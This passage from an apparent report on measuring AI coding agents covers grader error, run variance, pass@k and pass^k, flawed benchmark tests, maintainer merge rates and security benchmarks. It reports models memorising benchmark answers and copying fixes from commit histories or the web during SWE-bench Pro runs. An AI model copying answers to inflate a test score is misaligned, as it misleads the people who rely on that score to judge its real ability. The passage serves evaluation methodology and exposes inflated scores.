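Here p is the observed rate, and "sens" and "spec" are the estimated sensitivity and specificity. If engineers check 100 flawed and 100 sound changes, the interval around 2.6% runs from zero to about 7%. Almost all the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most changes are sound and a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to every sound change. If engineers check 1,000 sound changes, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.5% to 5%.

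But engineers who have time to check 1,100 changes could draw them at random and count the failures directly. At the same failure rate, their interval would run from about 1.8% to 3.8%, with no correction needed. A model grader therefore saves less work than it seems to when failures are rare. It can save more when developers reuse it for many models, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this requires the grader to make the same errors on each. Engineers could also check every flagged change, which removes the false alarms, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

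Even a good grader's error rates can be very uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The specificity comes from 3 errors on 94 pairs, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The correction for grader error divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which approaches zero for a poor grader and magnifies every error. A sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55% would magnify errors nearly seven times.

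### Differences between runs and between machines

The same agent can get a different score when it is rerun on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The models scored between about 16% and 64%, and a model near 100% would have less room to vary.

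Setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run a model also introduce small differences. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens (fragments of text), then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

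Developers can average out this variation by running the test several times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, in a typical comparison on the same 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. A claim about similar tasks in general also carries uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which more runs can't remove. In an example from Miller with task difficulty spread evenly, four attempts per task halve the variance of a score, and unlimited attempts remove only two-thirds of it.

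Results from repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated, so testers who attempt each of 500 tasks ten times should average the attempts for each task before computing the standard error. This leaves 500 data points rather than 5,000. The rule of three assumes independent trials too. If a developer gets its 3,000 clean trials by attempting 300 tasks ten times each, and failures tend to recur on the same tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate may be closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

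Computing resources can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. The harness and tasks stayed the same, and only the computing resources changed. The model scored 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits.

This was partly because strict limits caused crashes. The system stopped any task that briefly exceeded its memory allowance, and such errors affected 5.8% of tasks under strict limits but 0.5% without them. Allowing three times the recommended resources prevented most of these errors without clearly changing the score. With even more resources, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench,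 five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

A confidence interval does not cover this kind of difference, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Developers should state the resources guaranteed to each task, the resource limit at which the system stops it, and the time allowed. Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism until the setups are documented and matched. That seems sensible, although its engineers did not rigorously test other companies' models.

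Infrastructure problems can also reduce the number of tasks that are scored. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. The missing 23 tasks make up 4.6% of the benchmark, which is larger than many of the published leads of one model over another. A developer should report how many tasks it left out and why, and also give the score with every missing task counted as a failure.

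### Many comparisons at once

If a developer compares two equally good models on 20 independent measures, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the allowed chance of a false alarm on each measure falls to 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% but makes real differences harder to detect.

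Dunnett's test compares many models with one baseline. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it to compare several models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and found no evidence of a difference for four of them, which does not establish that those four are equal to Gemini. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a study claims to find. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to its main tests and labelled the others exploratory. For rankings, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a free program that widens the intervals to account for all the comparisons and groups models that are statistically tied.

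None of these corrections helps if readers don't know how many comparisons or runs there were. In the typical case Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the standard deviation between identical runs was 1.5 points. A developer that ran an agent ten times and published only the best run would therefore overstate the agent's score by about 2.3 points on average.

A developer doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests if it sets a threshold for each failure rate in advance and claims success only if every rate passes. If any rate is truly too high, it has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance of a false claim is also at most 5%. The developer does need the correction if it can choose afterwards which rates to advertise.

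## Measuring whether the code works, and works every time

Most published scores for code models are the share of tasks where the model's code passed prepared tests on the first attempt. The shop's maintainer would also want to know whether the agent would pass again next week, and whether code that passes the tests works.

### One success, or success every time

Suppose an agent attempts the same task ten times and succeeds seven times. Its success rate per attempt, called pass@1, is 70%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

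To estimate them, count the groups of k attempts that testers could pick from the n attempts they ran. Write C(n, k) for the number of such groups and c for the number of successes. A group contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. Another C(c, k) groups contain nothing but successes. So:

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
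>
> pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Ten attempts, seven of them successful, contain 120 groups of three. Only one group has three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In 35 groups all three attempts succeed, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, and a developer could truthfully advertise this agent with either number.

The pass@k formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which warns against simply putting the observed 70% into 1 − (1 − p)^k. That shortcut gives 97% here, and its estimates are too low on average. The matching shortcut for pass^k, 0.7³, gives 34% and tends to be too high. Both are biased because chance errors in the observed rate don't cancel out after raising to a power.

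Applying the shortcut to an average over many tasks is a much bigger mistake. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt. From that average, the shortcut gives a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The real values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others never. Testers should therefore calculate both measures for each task and then average them, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends. They should also reset the machine between attempts, because an agent that finds its own half-finished fix has an easier task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas assume earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones.

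Pass@1 suits a maintainer who accepts the first answer, because it estimates how often that answer will work. Pass@k is useful to someone who can try several answers and recognise the right one, such as a team with very good tests. For the maintainer, it would count successes among later answers that she would never see. She also needs pass^k if the agent will repeat the same job, such as updating the shop's libraries every week. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for repeated work, where many customers make nearly the same request and each expects it to succeed.

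The gap between succeeding on a single attempt and succeeding on every attempt is still wide in recent coding agents. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 284 software tasks three times each. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43.5% of attempts but got all three right on only 29.2% of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 31.6% and 14.4%.

Consistency can also change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20, with 46.9%. These pass^20 figures use the shortcut formula, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 still earns about a third of a point. Astra was less consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol on the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench*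 (2026). Both scored 44% on single attempts, but over eight attempts Astra fell to 13% and Sol to 18%. A developer therefore can't measure consistency on one kind of work and claim it for another.

A count of the tasks an agent always passes, always fails and sometimes passes may be more useful to a team than either formula. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent built on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, through 32 scenarios five times each. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. If a team knows which kinds of task give mixed results, it can check those most carefully.

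### Tests that accept wrong code

All of these figures count an attempt as a success if the code passes the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified is still wrong. They had a language model write extra tests for lines of code that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write deliberately wrong fixes that still passed all the tests, and write further tests to catch those fixes. This is a form of mutation testing, in which testers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

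The researchers ran the stronger tests on 11,041 fixes that had passed the original ones, all from the 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these fixes, about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent from first place to fifth.

One task was to change how Django, a web framework, gives a database password to another program that accepts only text. The human fix converted the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' fixes did not. Those 25 passed because the original test used a password that was already text.

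One could object that a password that isn't text is an unlikely case, and that the request never mentioned it. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid unfair tests by loosening any that depended on details of the human fix, and by having three models vote on whether each altered fix was really wrong. But the procedure still relies largely on models' judgement, so some of the 2,184 fixes may have been acceptable. I would treat the 20% as a rough estimate, though even half of it would be larger than most leads on the leaderboard.

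Reviewers looking for wrong fixes by hand could start with changes that nobody asked for. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), faulty extra changes accounted for 36.4% of the fixes that were certainly incorrect.

Tests are weakest when the task is to improve code without changing what it does. On the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, every model would have scored 60–80% on the tests alone. Raghavendra and colleagues also had a model grade each change against a checklist written by engineers, with items such as whether the agent had removed the old duplicate code. The models met the checklist's required items 15 to 40 percentage points less often than they passed the tests.

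A passing run can also look lucky. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that 10.7% of the passing ones involved blind retries, repeated breakages, missing checks or a haphazard order of work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. The code from such a run may still be good, so testers shouldn't subtract these passes from the score. Repeating the task shows more directly whether the agent was lucky.

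### Tests that reject right code

OpenAI has audited two well-known coding benchmarks this year and withdrawn its support for both.

OpenAI's February audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reports that engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the request didn't specify. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the request didn't mention. One request described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

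The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it covers only the audited sample, which consisted of problems that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside the sample. Even 16% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. In July, OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and retracted the recommendation.

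| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Five engineers per task; separately, AI agents with a researcher making the final decision |
| Tasks judged flawed | About 82 | 249 by the engineers, 200 by the agents and researcher |
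| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 34.1% and 27.4%; OpenAI's estimate is about 30% |

The flaws in SWE-bench Pro distort scores in both directions. The engineers named weak tests, which make a task easier to pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. About another 25% have faults that should generally make a task harder, such as overly strict tests or misleading requests. A model that worked only from the request might therefore level off at around 75%. The best models scored 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. They may have inferred some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, but they may also have memorized the answers.

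### Answers the model already had

Contamination is likely when a benchmark uses public code, because developers also train models on public code. OpenAI tested for it by giving GPT-5 the full details of each SWE-bench Verified task and up to 15 turns to elicit them from another model. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the request omitted, and the version of Django that introduced that parameter.

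This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from this. Testers can estimate the gain by comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training data ends. The two sets have to be equally hard, which testers can check by running an older model that had seen neither.

An agent can also find the answer during the test, because the fix to an old problem is often on the web or in the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from commit histories. A blog post by the software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own models, in which Claude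 Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The model lost only about a sixth of its original successes, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking anything up. Some of the loss may also have occurred because the model could no longer read ordinary documentation, which a programmer would be free to use. Whether or not a model that copies a fix is deliberately gaming the test, the maintainer's next feature has no published fix to copy, so the lower score is closer to what she can expect.

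OpenAI named no successor to SWE-bench Pro and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. SWE Atlas is one such benchmark, with tasks that engineers wrote from scratch using 18 public projects. Its developers found no clear sign of memorised answers in the two categories they checked. But its published intervals are too narrow because they count three attempts at one task as three separate tasks. Two other newer benchmarks also use repeated runs. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), DeepSWE publishes four outcomes for each task and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts.

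Repeated runs don't improve the tests, and harder tasks don't come with better ones. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, they could strengthen the tests for about the same share of tasks as in the easier benchmark.

### What maintainers would merge

A fix can be correct and still be unwelcome in a project. METR has studied this twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge unchanged. Reviewers estimated that even those that passed the tests would need another 26 minutes of human work on average.

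Only four of the 15 passed the tests, so "none of 15" does not describe code that passes tests, though people have quoted it that way. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. Zero mergeable out of four is compatible with a true merge rate as high as 53%. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

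The 2026 study is much stronger evidence. The projects' own maintainers would have merged about half of the passing fixes. The study covered five models and 95 problems from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. METR got similar results with a more lenient standard, which counted a fix as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The least certain step is dividing by 68%, the share of human fixes that maintainers accepted. That baseline comes from only 47 fixes, and its interval runs from about 54% to 80%. A model whose fixes maintainers merged 34% of the time would get a scaled score of 50%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty in the baseline. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they would normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human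 fixes.

METR found weak evidence that merge rates are rising more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time, so it is too early to say the gap is growing.

The reasons for rejection are worth publishing along with the merge rate. The share of fixes that maintainers would merge hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one passed them and failed only for code quality. This is an improvement for a team willing to tidy up the code, and it wouldn't show in the merge rate alone.

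### Renamed variables and reworded requests

A robustness test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the result changes. In TREAT, Gao and colleagues altered short programs in four ways that left the output the same, then asked models to predict that output.

The results cover only 16 of TREAT's 26 models. Their scores fell by 14.1% on average across the four kinds of change:

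| Change to the program | Average fall |
|---|---|
| New names, rearranged conditions, useless code | 9.5% |
| Misleading comments | 16.0% |
| Misleading print statements | 16.5% |
| Plausible but wrong hint about the answer | 14.4% |

The paper's text gives a 20.0% fall for misleading comments, but the results for individual models average 16.0%. The falls appear to be relative to each model's original score. GPT-4o got 73.1% of the original programs right, so its 28.3% fall with misleading print statements took it to about 52%.

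The seven models that reasoned at length before answering lost 4.6% on average, while the nine that answered directly lost 21.5%. GPT-5 lost nothing. The paper's statement that all models got substantially worse is therefore too strong, and its overall average of 14.1% is a poor guide to current models, which mostly reason before they answer. GPT-5 also scored 99.5% on the original programs, so the test is probably too easy to reveal much about its successors.

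A misleading comment isn't quite a neutral change either, because a human programmer might reasonably believe it even though it doesn't affect the output. In real projects, a comment that contradicts the code is often a sign that the code is wrong. The renaming test is a fairer measure of whether a model follows the program's logic.

TREAT reports less about reworded requests, which matter more to the maintainer because she could phrase her two sentences in many ways. Gao and colleagues wrote each prompt in three versions, two of them paraphrases by GPT-4o that they checked by hand. In tests of code review and of spotting vulnerabilities, the choice of version could move Claude 3.5 Haiku from 3rd place to 18th. This change in rank probably exaggerates the change in performance. On code review, for instance, all 26 models scored between 26.9% and 31.7%, so a change of a point or two can move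 a model past many others.

To test whether rewording a request affects the result when the model writes code, a developer could take a few hundred real requests and have people paraphrase each one without adding or removing any requirement. The model should attempt each paraphrase, and also attempt the original wording several times. If the result differs on 15% of tasks when the wording changes and on 13% when nothing changes, the wording has almost no effect, and the developer's main problem is inconsistency.

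### What a report should give

A developer's report on correctness could look like this, with invented numbers:

> Our engineers wrote 500 tasks after the model's training cutoff. The agent attempted each task five times on a freshly reset machine, without access to the project's later history. It passed the tests on 70% of attempts (95% confidence interval 66.7% to 73.3%). It passed all five attempts on 52% of tasks, some on 34% and none on 14%. Engineers reviewed random samples of the results and judged that 12% of the passing changes were wrong and 5% of the failing ones were right. We therefore estimate that 63% of attempts produced working code. Maintainers would have merged 60% of the passing changes as they stood, compared with 80% of human changes that they reviewed without knowing who had written them. When we reworded the requests, the agent passed on 68% of attempts.

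The 63% comes from keeping 88% of the passes and adding back 5% of the failures (0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.05). Its interval should be wider than the raw score's because the engineers reviewed only samples.

Several checks can expose an inflated score:

| Check | Result that suggests inflation |
|---|---|
| Find out how many attempts the score allows | The headline is pass@k with k above 1, or the best of several runs |
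| Run stronger tests on the code that passed | Many passes become failures |
| Have engineers read a random sample of passing code | Some of it doesn't do what the request asked |
| Repeat the test with the web and commit history closed | The score falls by more than the loss of documentation can explain |
| Compare equally hard tasks from before and after the end of the training data | The model does better on the older tasks |
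| Compare the score with the share of tasks that auditors consider passable | The score is higher |
| Reword the requests | The score falls by more than it varies between identical runs |

An outsider with only the published score can do very few of these. Most of the others require the tasks and the code the model wrote, so a developer should release both or, if the tasks have to stay secret, show them to an independent auditor.

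## Measuring whether the code is secure, and whether its parts are real and free to use

Ordinary tests rarely show whether a stranger could take over an account through the shop's password reset page, whether the mail library the page uses is genuine, or whether any of the page's code came from a project whose licence the shop can't accept.

### Weaknesses and the CWE catalogue

A weakness is a type of programming mistake that can give an attacker an opening. A vulnerability is one instance of it that an attacker can exploit in a particular program. The organisation MITRE maintains a numbered catalogue of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which has more than 940 categories according to Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. Several of them could easily occur in the shop:

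| Weakness | How it could appear in the shop |
|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | The page pastes whatever a customer types into a database query, so an attacker can type part of a query and read other customers' records |
| Cross-site scripting, or XSS (CWE-79; CWE-80 is a narrower form) | The page displays a customer's name without cleaning it, so a script hidden in the name runs in the browser of anyone who views it |
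| Log injection (CWE-117) | The page copies the e-mail field into a log unchanged, so an attacker can include a line break and forge an entry |
| Broken cryptography (CWE-327) | The shop protects passwords with an outdated algorithm that attackers can break |
| Weak password recovery (CWE-640) | Reset links follow a pattern, so a stranger can guess one |

Researchers can use CWE numbers to check whether two studies tested for the same mistake. The numbers are less useful for judging how thorough a test is. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) points out that CWE entries vary in severity and can contain one another, so a benchmark that covers more of them isn't necessarily broader.

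### Scanners, model judges and exploits

Testers can look for weaknesses in generated code with a static scanner, a judging model or an exploit test. A static scanner reads the code without running it and looks for known insecure patterns. A judging model assesses whether the code is secure. In an exploit test, also called a dynamic test, testers run the code and attack it.

| Method | What it tends to miss | What it tends to flag wrongly |
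|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | Insecure code that matches none of its rules | Secure code that resembles an insecure pattern |
| Model judge | Flaws that depend on code elsewhere in the project | Safe functions whose safeguards are elsewhere in the project |
| Exploit test | Flaws for which nobody wrote an attack | Very little, if the testers defined a successful attack correctly |

Security scanners can miss many weaknesses and can also flag secure code. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CodeQL, a widely used scanner from GitHub. CodeQL's rule for detecting careless checks of web addresses caught two insecure versions of a function, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test of GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted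 weakness in 18% of code samples and people found it in 74%.

Unlike exploit tests, scanners can examine parts of a program that no test runs. They also take little enough compute to use on everything a model writes.

Evidence on model judges is mixed. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCodePLT*, gave six models flawed and repaired code and asked which samples were vulnerable and to which weakness. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of flaws found, and is 1 for a perfect judge. The best scores were 0.65 for Python, 0.43 for Java and 0.36 for C and C++. Current models probably do better. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilot?*, found that most models identify vulnerable code well but struggle to name the type of flaw, which may explain some of the low scores. They also trained a judge that agreed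 closely with human experts. A developer who uses a model judge should also test it on code that has been altered without changing its behaviour, since Wu and colleagues report that the accuracy of such detectors often collapses after these changes.

A working exploit proves that the code has a flaw, but code that passes every exploit test may still have a flaw that nobody tried to attack. The pass rate is therefore an upper bound on the share of secure code, as Vero and colleagues note, and a developer should describe it that way. A sensible approach is to scan all the code, attack a random sample, and have engineers examine the cases where the two methods disagree. The developer can then correct the scanner's rate for its errors, as with any other grader.

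### Scoring function and security on the same output

Code can also pass a security test because it doesn't work. An attack on a page that doesn't load will fail, and a scanner will find nothing wrong with an empty function. Testers therefore have to check that the same piece of code both works and is secure.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. Its code works on 80 and passes a security scan on 60:

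| | Passes the scan | Fails the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Doesn't work | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The joint pass rate, the share of all tasks on which the code does both, is 45%. The separate rates of 80% and 60% don't determine it, because they are compatible with any joint rate from 40% to 60%. Averaging them gives 70%, which overstates the share of usable code by 25 points.

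Of the 80 working programs, 35 (44%) are insecure. Santos de Moura and colleagues call this share the conditional vulnerability rate. It matters to a team that merges any code that works.

In *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend making joint success the main result and publishing the two separate rates beside it, because different failures can produce the same joint rate. They also object to treating a lack of scanner warnings as proof of security. The security check should match the attack that the developer claims the code resists.

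Scoring function and security on separate tasks has misled researchers. SafeCoder is a training method meant to make models write safer code. Its developers used separate tasks and found that a small model, CodeLlama-7b, became much more secure without working less well. Peng and colleagues then tested the model with and without SafeCoder training, scoring function and security on the same tasks. With the training, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among the working programs, the insecure share barely changed, from 55% to 52%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

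### SeCodePLT, BaxBench and CWEval

Researchers have built several benchmarks that score function and security together. They differ most in how much code the model has to write.

| | SeCodePLT | BaxBench | CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than 5,900, including about 1,600 that people checked | 392 (28 applications in 14 frameworks each) | 119 |
| What the model writes | A function, or the missing part of one | The whole server side of a web application | The body of one function |
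| Languages | Python, C, C++, Java | Six, including Python, JavaScript and PHP | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python |
| Types of weakness | 44 | 13 | 31 |
| Main metric | Shares of code that fails, works insecurely, or works securely | Joint pass rate, called sec_pass@k | Joint pass rate, called func-sec@k |

*SeCodePLT* starts from examples that each contain a task, a vulnerable and a repaired solution, and tests for both function and security. A language model reworded the tasks and renamed variables to produce up to ten versions of each example. The benchmark includes a version only if both solutions work and only the repaired one passes the security tests. Many of the C and C++ tasks are functions from real projects, and the test replays an input known to have triggered the flaw. Even the best of the six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, failed to produce working code on more than half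 of the C and C++ tasks. The versions of an example are closely related, so the benchmark gives less information than 5,900 independent tasks would.

BaxBench is closer to the maintainer's situation because the model builds a complete web service from a specification. Security experts wrote attacks for each application, covering 3.3 types of weakness on average. Some attacks send hostile requests, while others inspect the database afterwards for passwords stored without proper protection. The same attacks can be run against every framework because they use only what the specification defines. In early 2025, the best of 11 models achieved a joint pass rate of 35%, and attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. That result is too old to describe current models, but the method is still sound.

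Each CWEval task has one reference solution that works but is insecure and another that works and is secure, which shows that a secure answer is possible. The task descriptions don't mention security. Santos de Moura and colleagues recently generated 100 programs per task with each of 32 models, or 380,800 in all. Among each family's newest flagship models, the share of all programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

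They call this share the functionality-security gap, and they report that Google's gap has barely changed since Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap makes the progress look smaller than it was:

| | Works | Works and is secure | Gap | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 38% | 31 points | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 points | 30% |

The newer model writes many more working programs, so it has more chances to write one that works but is insecure. A team that replaced the old model with the new one would merge about a third fewer insecure programs per hundred working ones. Developers should therefore publish the joint pass rate and the conditional rate, and treat the gap as secondary.

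An upgrade can still make particular weaknesses worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were also more likely than older models to write code that lets an attacker exhaust a server's resources with crafted input. Their code lets the user supply a search pattern in a more powerful notation, instead of using a plain text search as the older models' code did, and an attacker can write a pattern that takes extremely long to process.

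The rates also depend on the prompt and the programming language. When programs had to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure but only 4% of the Python ones were, because the usual Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm. When programs had to load a certain kind of data file, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure and none of the JavaScript ones were. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, which is arguably a trap, but a realistic one because real projects contain plenty of unsafe code for a model to imitate. A developer should report what the prompts contained, and shouldn't draw firm conclusions about a single weakness in CWEval, since it tests several of them with only one or two tasks each.

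### What Veracode's average hides

Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, publishes the best-known regular test of security in generated code. Veracode (2026) announced in October that 18 models had written secure code on 62% of tasks on average, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first place with 73%.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (summer 2026) tests each model on 80 tasks, 20 for each of four weaknesses. The model fills in the missing part of a function, and Veracode's own scanner classifies the result as secure or insecure. Veracode checks whether the code compiles, but not whether it works. Veracode says that secure code that didn't do the job was extremely rare in a small sample checked by hand.

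The October averages for the four weaknesses are far apart:

| Weakness | Tasks with secure code |
|---|---|
| Broken cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% |

Models nearly always avoid two of these four mistakes and nearly always make the other two, so the 62% average doesn't show how often they write secure code for a particular task. It would badly mislead a maintainer whose page displays customers' names and writes to a log. She also couldn't tell from any of these figures whether a stranger can guess a password reset link, since weak password recovery isn't among the four.

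The plain mean of the four rates by weakness is 50.5%, compared with the headline of 62%. Unequal weights can't explain the gap if Veracode still used 20 tasks per weakness. Even with perfect scores on cryptography and SQL injection, a 62% average would require secure code on at least 24% of the remaining tasks, and the published rates for those average 15.5%. The headline and the rates by weakness therefore almost certainly describe different sets of models. The headline is the plain mean of the 18 listed scores. The rates by weakness probably cover all the models Veracode has tested since the series began, which numbered more than 100 by the summer. The summer report has the same mismatch, with a headline of 56.3% and a mean across weaknesses of 49.3%.

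So the rates by weakness don't describe the newest models, and the announcement doesn't give separate rates for the leaders. But a model that scored 73% passed about 58 of the 80 tasks. Even if it passed all 40 tasks on the other weaknesses, it must have written secure code on at least 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, or 45%. The leaders are therefore much better at avoiding these two weaknesses than the published averages of 18% and 13% suggest.

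The reported six-point rise also needs care because it compares two mostly different groups of models. Only Qwen 3.7-Max appears in both the July and October lists. With 80 tasks, the 95% interval around 73% runs from about 62% to 82%, which covers the scores of the top ten models. Veracode also calls 73% a record, but according to its summer report, GPT-5 Mini scored 72% the year before, a difference of less than one task.

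Veracode's explanations of its results have changed faster than the results themselves. In the summer, it attributed poor results on cross-site scripting to an "architectural limitation" that more training data would not solve. In October, after results improved, it called the same weakness the easiest to fix through pattern recognition. The measurements may still be sound, but readers should judge them separately from the explanations.

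### Flaws per thousand lines

Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure coding and software for managing AI-written code, announced results in November 2026 from over 15,000 applications it had built with more than 30 models. The applications contained 41.3 million lines of code, and the models produced between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. For comparison, the company cites separate research from Stanford University that found about 0.08 per 1,000 lines in changes written by people alone.

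At face value, the best model is three times as bad as people and the worst is 46 times as bad. The comparison is weak, and the company partly concedes this by noting that the methods differ. People were changing existing software, while the models were building new applications. The announcement also doesn't say what detected the flaws or how severe a flaw had to be to count.

Counting flaws by lines also rewards wordy code. If two models build the same application with six flaws each, one in 2,000 lines and the other in 6,000, the first has 3 flaws per 1,000 lines and the second has 1, even though the shop would be equally exposed with either. Flaws per completed application would be a fairer rate, provided the applications do the same things.

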